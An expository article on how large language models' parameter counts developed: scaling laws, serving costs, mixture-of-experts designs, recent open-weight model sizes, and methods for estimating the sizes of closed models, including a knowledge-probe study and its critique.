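The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter as a calibration based on actual training runs rather than a value that follows neatly from the formula. The best ratio also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek that found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text.

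The formula itself has come under criticism too. It assumes that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on the amount of text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs, one with 404 combinations of model size and text and one with 134. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. Its errors reach several percent where a model has very little or very much text for its size. They therefore added one more exponent, k:

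L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary reduced the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their comparisons.

Videau and colleagues report that, at the compute of the largest current models, the new formula and the earlier one differ up to a hundredfold in the best number of tokens per parameter. The best model size varies with the square root of this ratio, so it differs up to tenfold. The new formula matched their measured optima more closely, but their largest test runs used about 10²² FLOP, so the hundredfold figure is a long extrapolation.

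This uncertainty matters less for the models of 2021 and 2022 than it might seem. With 10 tokens per parameter, the best size for PaLM's compute is 205 billion parameters, and with 70 it is 78 billion. Only a ratio of 1.4 would make PaLM's actual size the best one. Chinchilla's test scores, which do not depend on any formula, are good evidence against a ratio that low.

### What the dates allow

Hoffmann posted the paper on 29 March 2022, more than five months after the announcement of MT-NLG and a few days before that of PaLM. DeepMind (2022) presented the result on its website on 12 April. A training run like PaLM's takes at least weeks, so Google had settled on 540 billion parameters before the paper came out.

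The paper cannot explain why the record grew so slowly between GPT-3 and MT-NLG, because Kaplan's law was the accepted guide in those 17 months and favoured larger models than anyone built. The limited growth of compute can explain part of the shortfall, however. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, the best model size under Kaplan's law grows about threefold, or 0.47 orders of magnitude. Developers following that law could therefore have sustained the trend of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year in Villalobos and colleagues' data only by increasing their compute much faster than they did.

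The revised scaling laws explain the period after March 2022 well. Lohn writes that trillion-parameter models had seemed "just around the corner" before the paper, and that afterwards the best models often had fewer parameters than older ones. But publication delays complicate this explanation. A company that decided in late 2021 to build a successor to MT-NLG might have trained it in the first half of 2022 and published it between late 2022 and mid-2023. The paper could have stopped such a project only if the company took it seriously at once, even though it had already made its plans.

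The explanation accounts for more of the pause if developers knew the result before it was public, as those at DeepMind must have. Chinchilla needed about as much compute as Gopher, whose training took 920 hours. To finish before publication on a similar cluster, Chinchilla's training would have had to start by mid-February 2022, after the hundreds of smaller runs used to choose its size. Lohn dates the model to 2021 but gives no source. DeepMind's researchers therefore probably knew by the end of 2021, when they were publishing Gopher, that it was too large.

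It is less clear whether Google's PaLM team knew about DeepMind's early results. They used more than two and a half times as much text as Kaplan's law called for, which would make sense if they did, but a team that had fully accepted those results would not have chosen 540 billion parameters. They may instead have used more text because they had more good text available, or because they wanted a model no harder to run than MT-NLG.

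Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI's GPT-4 would be no bigger than GPT-3 but would use more compute. That plan fits the revised law better than Kaplan's, and it suggests that OpenAI had found something similar on its own, months before DeepMind published. The evidence is thin, and Erdil estimates that GPT-4 ended up with 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But if Altman described the plan correctly, OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the few organizations able to build a record-sized dense model, had lost their main reason to do so by the end of 2021.

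## The cost of serving, and models that use only part of their parameters

The revised scaling laws gave developers a reason to train smaller models even if nobody ever used them. Serving, which means running a finished model to answer users, adds a second reason, because a larger model costs more to run for every token. This cost explains much of what happened to model sizes after GPT-4. It explains less of the pause in 2021 and 2022, because the two largest dense models of those years had almost no users.

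### Reading a trillion bytes for every token

A language model writes one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips move all the active parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, where each parameter takes part in two operations. In training, the chips use a parameter for thousands of tokens each time they load it, so loading adds little time. When the model writes for a single user, loading takes nearly all the time.

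At 2 bytes each, PaLM's 540 billion parameters occupy 1.08 TB, so a company would need at least 14 chips with 80 GB of memory to hold the model, compared with five for GPT-3. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google ran PaLM on 64 of its own TPU v4 chips. Each chip can read 1.2 TB per second from its memory and perform 275 trillion operations per second. At these speeds, the 64 chips take 14 milliseconds to read the parameters once but only 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With one user, the chips' arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

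The remedy is to serve many users in a batch. The chips load each parameter once and apply it to the next token of every user's text, instead of loading it again for each user. By the figures above, the arithmetic takes as long as the loading when the batch has about 230 users. Making the batch larger than that does little to reduce the cost per token.

Even with batching, the chips must store a separate KV cache for each user, which holds the intermediate results of attention for all the earlier tokens, and read it again for every new token. Pope and colleagues calculate that for a model of over 500 billion parameters with standard attention, 512 users with 2,048 tokens of text each would need 3 TB of cache, three times the size of the model. PaLM uses a variant called multiquery attention, in which the parallel parts of an attention layer share one set of stored results. Together with a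 better way of dividing the cache among the chips, this allowed texts about 32 times as long in the same memory.

### What it took to serve PaLM

Google's engineers split every grid of parameters across all 64 chips. They cut the grids along both sides, which reduces the data each chip has to exchange in proportion to the square root of the number of chips. With cuts along only one side, that amount would have stayed the same however many chips they added, and the connections between chips would soon have become the bottleneck. For long prompts in large batches, where the text takes up more memory than the parameters, they switched to a layout that leaves the text in place and moves the parameters. They could also store each parameter in one byte instead of two, with no noticeable loss of quality.

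The table gives two of their configurations for writing text. The last row is a rough estimate that applies the A100 price of $1.50 an hour to the TPU v4, which has a slightly lower peak speed.

| | Fast replies | Low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a batch | 64 | 512 |
| Bytes per parameter | 1 | 2 |
| Time per token | 28 ms | 94 ms |
| Utilization | 14% | 33% |
| Tokens per second, all users together | 2,250 | 5,460 |
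| Cost per million tokens | $12 | $5 |

Even the slower configuration gives each user about 11 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Processing a prompt is more efficient than generating text, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once, and utilization reached 76% for prompts in large batches. Generating each token took hardly longer with a batch of 64 than with a batch of one, so serving only one user at a time on the same hardware would cost more than $700 per million tokens.

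PaLM was therefore expensive to serve but usable. NVIDIA had also published speed tests for serving MT-NLG on A100s, with utilization of up to 46%. The arithmetic also shows no threshold just above 540 billion parameters. Pope and colleagues found that with large batches the cost per token rises in proportion to model size, and they estimate that the shortest achievable time per token rises roughly with the square root of model size. At those rates, a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost a little under twice as much per token as PaLM, and its shortest time per token would be about 36% longer.

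The one well-documented case of a developer limiting a model's size for the sake of serving involves a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that built it, told Villalobos and colleagues that it had stopped at 20 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one GPU. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model needs 40 GB. A model twice the size would fill an 80 GB GPU and leave no space for the cache.

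This could help explain the parameter gap, which begins at 20 billion, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that it mattered much to other developers. Meta also wanted to make large models more accessible, yet it ran OPT-175B on 16 V100s. Splitting a model across chips is easier for serving than for training, because data passes through the layers in only one direction. Villalobos and colleagues also found that papers often describe the hardware used for training but rarely that used for serving.

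### Smaller models trained for longer

The Chinchilla study looked for the model with the lowest loss for a given training compute. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least computation over its whole life:

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed for users)

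The second term has a factor of 2 because serving requires no backward calculation. If nobody uses the model, the Chinchilla size is best, but any use makes a smaller model better. The Chinchilla size minimizes training compute for a given loss, so a slightly smaller model can reach the same loss with slightly more text and almost the same training compute. The compute needed to serve it, meanwhile, falls in proportion to its size. Training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal is called overtraining, though the name is misleading if the model has many users.

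Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for users. The best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%. Light use barely changes the decision. A developer who wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects to process only 100 billion tokens would do best with a 6-billion-parameter model.

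Counting operations understates the effect, because chips achieve lower utilization when they write text than when they train. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilization in training and 1% in writing. On those assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 2 trillion tokens of use costs 36% more over its life than the cheapest equivalent model, although it takes only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient one. But 1% is pessimistic for a busy service, since Google measured 14% to 33% with PaLM.

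They also trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and 10 to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, to check that small models keep improving with so much text. The loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts, and only the smallest model was trained at the most extreme ratio. Their examples also rely on the original Chinchilla constants, which favour more text per parameter than the corrected ones. There is therefore doubt about the exact sizes, but not about the direction of the effect. A more practical difficulty is that developers have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it.

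Under the corrected constants, the dense model with the lowest loss for GPT-4's training compute has about 420 billion parameters. A model half that size would need 2.7 times as much text and 35% more training compute to reach the same loss. It would use 420 billion fewer operations on each token it processed for users, which would offset the extra training compute after about 18 trillion tokens.

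Another way to get more out of a small model is distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one, for example on text the larger model has written. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small one to reproduce its probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the one token that follows. Fedus and Zoph distilled sparse models into dense ones that were up to 99% smaller and kept about 30% of the sparse models' improvement in quality. Somebody still has to train the large model first, so the largest model a company serves may not be the largest it has.

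### Why models shrank after GPT-4

In December 2024 Erdil estimated that the leading models had become about ten times smaller than GPT-4. Besides the switch to the Chinchilla law, he names the following causes:

- After ChatGPT and GPT-4, demand grew far faster than developers had expected, and serving became a large part of their costs. They responded with overtraining and distillation. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, but both have a version with 70 billion parameters.
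- Developers began to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token that the user sees, the cost and speed of each token matter much more.
- Developers increasingly trained models on text that other models had written. Generating good text takes a lot of compute, so a developer can spend more on training without making the model larger.

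Except for the switch in scaling laws, these factors became important mainly after the pause. Erdil writes that between 2020 and March 2023, developers chose model sizes to minimize the training compute needed for a given level of capability. If that is right, serving costs explain the smaller models of 2023 and 2024 but not why nobody in 2022 built a dense model larger than PaLM.

His cut-off date is probably too sharp. Google advertised the lower serving cost of its sparse model GLaM in December 2021. PaLM's multiquery attention helps little when the model reads a prompt but a lot when it generates text, which suggests that its designers already had users in mind. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta cited the lower serving cost of small models as a motive when it introduced the first LLaMA models in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4.

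OpenAI had the strongest early reason to consider the cost of serving. Sardana and colleagues cite a March 2021 post by the company as evidence that popular models can process billions of tokens a day. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and a training token takes three times as many operations as a served one, so serving would have matched the training compute after 900 billion tokens. If GPT-3 processed 2 billion tokens a day, that would have taken 15 months. At that volume, a much larger dense model would have cost OpenAI much more to serve each month.

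That still would not have justified shrinking the next model by much. At 2 billion tokens a day, it would take 24 years to reach the 18 trillion tokens at which halving the 420-billion-parameter model pays off. If training achieves 50% utilization and serving 14%, the time falls to seven years. Serving utilization would have to fall to 1% to bring it down to about six months. Users were also willing to pay for large models. In late 2024, OpenAI still charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, five to twelve times the estimated hardware cost of generating as many tokens with PaLM.

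Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of all machine learning compute goes to running models, but that figure covers the whole field and doesn't show how much serving limited record-size language models. MT-NLG and PaLM had few serving costs to limit their size. Serving costs better explain why the largest *deployed* dense models stayed near 175 billion parameters from 2020 until GPT-4.

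### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Most sparse models keep the attention part of each layer dense and replace the feed-forward part with a set of experts in some or all layers. Each expert is a complete feed-forward network with its own parameters. The division of labour among experts develops during training, and the designers do not assign them subjects such as law or chemistry.

At such a layer, a small grid of parameters called the router multiplies the token's list of numbers to produce one score per expert. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer then sends the token only to the experts with the highest probabilities. Switch uses one expert per token and GLaM uses two. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's probability and adds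 the results.

This multiplication also makes it possible to train the router. A tiny change in the router's parameters alters the probability by which the layer multiplies the output, so the training algorithm can adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Without the multiplication, there would usually be no indication of which way to adjust them, because a tiny change rarely affects which expert is chosen.

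Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few favourites. The experts usually sit on different chips, so the favourites' chips would be overloaded while the others waited. Fedus and Zoph therefore gave each expert a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 80 tokens. Any further tokens skip the expert and go on to the next layer unchanged. A higher factor means fewer skipped tokens but more wasted memory and computation.

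They also added a penalty for uneven use of the experts to the training loss. For each expert, they multiplied its share of the tokens by the average probability the router gave it, then summed these products and multiplied the sum by the number of experts. The result is 1 if use is perfectly even, and 64 if the router sends everything to one of 64 experts with full confidence. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty typically kept the share of skipped tokens below 1%.

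### What Switch and GLaM saved

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists the total and active parameters of several models. The last two columns below assume 2 bytes per stored parameter and 2 operations per active parameter.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Memory | Operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 | 175 | 0.35 TB | 350 |
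| PaLM (dense) | 540 | 540 | 1.08 TB | 1,080 |
| Switch | 1,571 | 1.5 | 3.1 TB | 3 |
| GLaM | 1,200 | 96.6 | 2.4 TB | 193 |

GLaM has 64 experts in every other layer, and each token uses 8% of its parameters. It scored higher than GPT-3 on average over 29 tests, with 68.1 against 65.2 when the prompt included several solved examples. Training it took about a third as much energy as training GPT-3, partly because Google used newer chips. Counting only active parameters, C ≈ 6ND gives a training compute of 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for 600 billion tokens, which is 11% more than GPT-3 and less than half as much as MT-NLG.

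A sparse model still has to keep all its experts in memory, because any token may need any of them. For GLaM, that takes at least 30 chips with 80 GB each. Batching also works less well. If 64 users each need two of 64 experts for their next token, and the router spreads them evenly at random, the chips have to load about 87% of the experts and use each for only two or three tokens. The service would need about 2,000 users to give each expert as many tokens as a dense model gets from 64. Du and colleagues therefore warn that sparse models cost more to serve when traffic is low. A sparse model is much better suited to a product with millions of users than to a research project with a few hundred.

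The table also shows why people who tracked model sizes discounted the total parameter counts of sparse models. Switch uses only about as many parameters for each token as GPT-2 had in 2019. Villalobos and colleagues left sparse models out when they compared size with training compute, because sparse and dense models scale differently.

The extra parameters do help, however. After the same number of training steps, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch model had a lower loss than Google's dense 11-billion-parameter T5, with about a seventh of the arithmetic per passage. But Fedus and Zoph also trained Switch-XXL, a sparse model with a quarter as many total parameters as the larger Switch model and about seven times as much arithmetic per passage. Switch-XXL had a slightly lower loss and scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, while the larger model scored 87.7. Fedus and Zoph could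 not fully explain this result. They also found that Switch-XXL improved on T5 more in recalling facts than in reasoning, although they had trained it on only about half as much text as T5.

They say that one reason few developers used sparse models by then was the success of dense ones. The others were complexity, unstable training and the traffic between chips. Google itself published PaLM, a dense model, four months after GLaM. By the end of 2022, some of its engineers saw sparse models as the way forward. Pope and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic and network traffic dense models require can fundamentally limit how well they can be served.

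### How sparse a model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, extended the Chinchilla approach to sparse models. They define sparsity S as the share of experts that a token does not use, which is 97% in GLaM's expert layers and 99.95% in those of Switch. They then trained models with many combinations of size and sparsity at several fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula

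L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters. The first two terms and e come from the Chinchilla formula. The other two terms depend on 1 − S, roughly the share of the model that is active. The last term lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size.

For a given compute budget, a sparser model reached a lower loss. The best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so each token took less arithmetic and the model could train on more text with the same compute. If memory is unlimited, the best sparsity approaches 100%. Total size still has a limit, because beyond a certain number of parameters there is too little compute to train them properly.

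Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, as a developer with limited memory must, and found that the best sparsity was lower for small models and for larger compute budgets. A small model that is also very sparse does too little arithmetic on each token. At equal loss, sparser models also did worse at reading comprehension, which matches the odd SQuAD result for Switch. The researchers suspect that sparser models do too little computation when they answer. Letting models write out their reasoning helped sparse models more than dense models of similar active size, which supports this explanation.

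The later study *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found the same basic pattern in its own training runs at five compute budgets, using a different definition of sparsity. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports that total parameters alone accounted for 93% of the variation in performance between its models, and active parameters alone for 64%. People who dismissed the total parameter counts of sparse models in 2021 were therefore right about training cost, but they may have underrated how much inactive parameters contribute to performance.

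The same study recommends using as few experts as the other constraints allow and activating as many of them as possible for each token. Within a memory limit, more experts means smaller ones. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that the best number of experts depends on the memory available. It reports that a sparse model can beat a dense one that takes up the same memory when the sparse model is trained for longer. On phones, where memory is very tight, *MobileMoE* (2026) puts the practical optimum at only four to eight experts.

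Sparse models also need enough text to keep their advantage, because the best ones train on more of it. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixtures of experts overfit more when developers repeat their training data, so a shortage of new text would weaken the case for very sparse models.

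## How large models have become since, and how their sizes are known

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, five times as many as PaLM. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020. Moonshot published the parameters, so anyone can check the total. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its leading models, and outside estimates for one of them, GPT-5.5, range from about 1 trillion to nearly 10 trillion parameters.

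### Models with published sizes

The files of an open-weight model list the dimensions of every grid of parameters, so anyone who has them can calculate the total number of parameters. The table shows six large models whose total and active parameter counts are both public.

| Released | Model | Developer | Type | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
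| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Dense | 405 | 405 | 100% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Sparse | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Sparse | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Sparse | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Sparse | 2,400 | 95 | 4.0% |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | Sparse | 1,100 | 55 | 5.0% |

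Llama 3.1 405B is the only dense model here. Erdil counted it among the largest leading models of late 2024, after serving costs had pushed sizes down. By one quality index, the two best open-weight models at that time had only 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both outperformed the original GPT-4.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the 405-billion-parameter version took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 times as much as PaLM. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best dense model for that compute has about 550 billion parameters. Meta therefore had enough compute to justify a dense model of PaLM's size, but it built one a quarter smaller.

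In 2024, the Beijing Academy of AI and China Telecom published Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model with a trillion parameters. They grew it from a model with 52 billion parameters and trained it only briefly at full size, so it is better described as a test of that growing method than as a successor to PaLM. No leading model with a published size is both dense and larger than PaLM.

Sparse models replaced dense ones above that size. Moonshot increased total parameters 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.3-fold in a year, according to its technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026). Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters, of which 95 billion are active. The company released the model on 3 August 2026 and planned to publish the parameters a week later, according to Quartz (2026).

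Other models have stayed closer to a trillion parameters. Ergo, the newest model in the table, has 1.1 trillion. *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (ABC Money, 2026) describes it as Amazon's first open-weight model developed in-house. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October, has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. The Mistral and DeepSeek models are both sparse.

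Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Kimi K3's developers saw this clustering as a problem. Open models had stayed near a trillion parameters while their developers improved them mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Kimi K3's developers expected the gains from better methods to reach a ceiling if the underlying model stayed the same size. They had a stake in this argument because they were introducing a larger model. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), called it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

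### Where the extra compute went

None of these models sets a record for total parameters, because Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion in October 2021. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, is a more useful comparison. Qwen3.8-Max has twice as many total parameters as GLaM and almost exactly the same number of active ones.

The amount of training text has grown more than model size. Google trained GLaM on 600 billion tokens and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3-Max, an earlier model with over a trillion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion, which is 60 times as many as GLaM for a model of roughly the same total size.

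A sparse design reduces the computation needed to train on so much text. Counting only active parameters, C ≈ 6ND gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2. That is only 18% more than for PaLM, though Moonshot trained almost twice as many total parameters on 20 times as much text.

Moonshot also reports that Kimi K2's training had no loss spikes, whereas PaLM's had about 20. Moonshot had added a technique to its training algorithm to address instability in the attention layers. This is a developer's account of its own run, and K2 differs from PaLM in many other ways, but it suggests that the instability seen in 2022 did not permanently prevent developers from training models with a trillion parameters.

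Storing a parameter takes less memory than it used to. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Kimi K3 in MXFP4, a format that uses slightly more than half a byte per parameter. If all of the model is in that format, it takes up about 1.5 TB. PaLM, with a fifth as many parameters, took up 1.08 TB at two bytes per parameter.

### A near miss with a half-published design

Before Moonshot published its technical report, outsiders knew Kimi K3's total size and that each token passes through 16 of its 896 experts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, but the true number is 104 billion.

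The estimate matches a simple calculation:

2,800 billion × 16 ÷ 896 = 50 billion

This would be right if the model consisted only of experts. But every token also passes through the attention parts and two shared experts that are always active. If X is the number of parameters in everything that is always active and E the number in the 896 experts, then

X + E = 2,800 billion

X + E × 16/896 = 104 billion

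Solving these gives about 55 billion parameters that are always active and 49 billion in the chosen experts. The estimate was nearly right for the experts but omitted the always-active parameters, so it was off by about a factor of two. For a closed model, an error of that size would be rather good, because outsiders usually know neither the total number of parameters nor the number of experts.

### Leaks and remarks

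Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters but gives no source. That figure has circulated since mid-2023 in accounts that describe the model as a mixture of experts, and OpenAI has never confirmed it.

The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is more plausible if the model is sparse than if it is dense. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that compute, a dense model of this size could have trained on only 1.9 trillion tokens, about one per parameter, and OpenAI seems to have known by 2021 that this ratio was too low. A sparse model with 350 billion active parameters could have trained on 10 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence, because the compute estimate may itself rest partly on the leaked details.

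If the leak is right, GPT-4 did not break PaLM's size record for dense models, and even its total parameter count was only slightly higher than that of Wu Dao 2.0, a sparse model from 2021.

Remarks by people close to a developer have been unreliable. In 2021, Feldman of Cerebras and OpenAI's Altman gave sizes for GPT-4 that differed by a factor of about 570. The leaked number is roughly 55 times smaller than Feldman's and 10 times larger than Altman's. OpenAI had not yet trained the model, so either man may have described the plan correctly at the time, but a remark about a future model is poor evidence of its final size.

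### Estimating size from speed and price

Users of a closed model can measure how fast it generates text and look up its price. Both reflect the cost of serving the model, which rises with its size. In December 2024, Erdil used speed and price to estimate the sizes of two leading models.

| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens | Parameters, according to Erdil |
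|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most 55 | $30 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion |

Erdil started from Epoch AI's model of serving costs, which calculates the cost per million tokens at different speeds on a given chip, in this case NVIDIA's H200 at $3 an hour. He ran the calculation for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it, looking for the size at which OpenAI could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second and still make a profit at $10 per million tokens. He arrived at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

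The method gave a less precise estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Erdil thought a very well optimized system might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. But Anthropic probably charged well above its costs, so Sonnet was probably much smaller than GPT-4. He also considered how little Sonnet slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens, and settled on 400 billion parameters as a reasonable guess.

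Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o by comparing it with scaled-down copies of GPT-4, which he assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters. His estimate is an eighth of that leaked figure, so any error in the figure carries over. The copies presumably kept GPT-4's proportions, so a sparser model could reach the same speed with more total parameters.

Speed and price depend on much besides a model's size. Amazon's Ergo, whose size is public, writes about 400 tokens per second on Amazon's cloud service and about 2,200 in a faster mode on a new chip, according to ABC Money. The model is the same, so the more than fivefold difference comes from the hardware and the way Amazon runs it. Ergo costs $3 per million output tokens, less than a third of GPT-4o's price in 2024, although it has over five times as many total parameters as Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. Estimating size from speed and price therefore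 requires current information about the developer's chips, and prices from different years are hard to compare. Within one company and one year, as with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, a large gap in both speed and price is decent evidence of a gap in size.

### Testing how many obscure facts a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates the sizes of closed models from the facts they have stored. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the date a small museum in Brazil opened can't be worked out, so a model has to store it, which takes parameters. Published estimates put the capacity at roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

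Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, the third for the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the hardest for the body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa river in northern Russia flows into. Other hard questions name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one paper, colleague or employer. Li assigned the tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it and the third does not.

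He then gave the questions to open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line between score and the logarithm of size. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the line is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Turning the formula around gives an estimate for a closed model:

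parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67. Ten to that power is about 4,700, so the estimated size is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. A score about five points higher would double the estimate.

The method estimates total parameters reasonably well for models of known size. Li left out one open-weight model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. But the method estimated 490 billion parameters for an NVIDIA model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

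A sparse model's total parameter count also predicts its score better than its active parameter count does, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, though part of the difference arises because the models have similar active counts.

### How 9.7 trillion became 1.5 trillion

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, repeated the analysis with Li's code and found two problems that affected the result.

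One was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer and gave zero for a refusal to answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the hard tiers were often negative. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. Models with fewer than a billion parameters therefore averaged about 0.05 instead of −0.39. The largest open-weight models gained much less, scoring 0.57 instead of 0.51.

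The floor raised the small models' scores and made the line too flat, so a given lead in score corresponded to too large a lead in size. With Li's code, a model that scored ten points higher than another was estimated to be 4.8 times as large, compared with 2.3 times without the floor. The effect grows with distance from the models of known size, and GPT-5.5 was well beyond them.

Some of the questions were also flawed. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names shared by at least two well-cited people, and other questions asked about places that share a name.

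After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.46 trillion, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan warn against treating this as a confident estimate of the true size. They see the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to analytical choices, but still think the basic idea is sound.

Their caution is justified, because their version also fits the known models less well, with an R² of 0.815 against 0.917 for the original. The original estimated Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, at 3.1 trillion, and theirs estimated it at 0.68 trillion. Both estimated DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, at between 560 and 590 billion.

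### The revised estimates

Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. He dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removed 89 ambiguous questions. His new estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 has an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. He also published the results for other scoring rules, here in trillions of parameters for GPT-5.5:

| Points for a wrong answer | With a floor at zero | Without a floor |
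|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| −0.25 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| −0.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 4.4 | 0.97 |

The lowest estimates come from the rules that fit the known models worst. With a penalty of −2 points and no floor, R² is only 0.72. A small penalty of −0.25 fits slightly better than none, with or without the floor, and gives estimates of 3 to 4 trillion parameters. This is some reason to prefer the upper half of the table, but a good fit among models below a trillion parameters is only weak evidence that the line stays straight above that size. Li had only two known sizes for the top of the line, about 1 trillion for the Kimi models and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max could now extend it.

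The original rule, with −1 point and a floor, now gives 4.9 trillion instead of 9.7 trillion. Li reports that removing the ambiguous questions changed individual estimates by less than 5% under the new scoring, so something else, such as changes to the calibration, probably caused most of the drop.

Refusals can also make a model look smaller than it is, because the new scoring counts a refusal the same as ignorance. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus line fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, with reasoning switched off in both, and the later versions decline to answer far more often. Li therefore treats such estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for a cautious model, but estimates can also be too high, as with the NVIDIA model that looked seven times too large.

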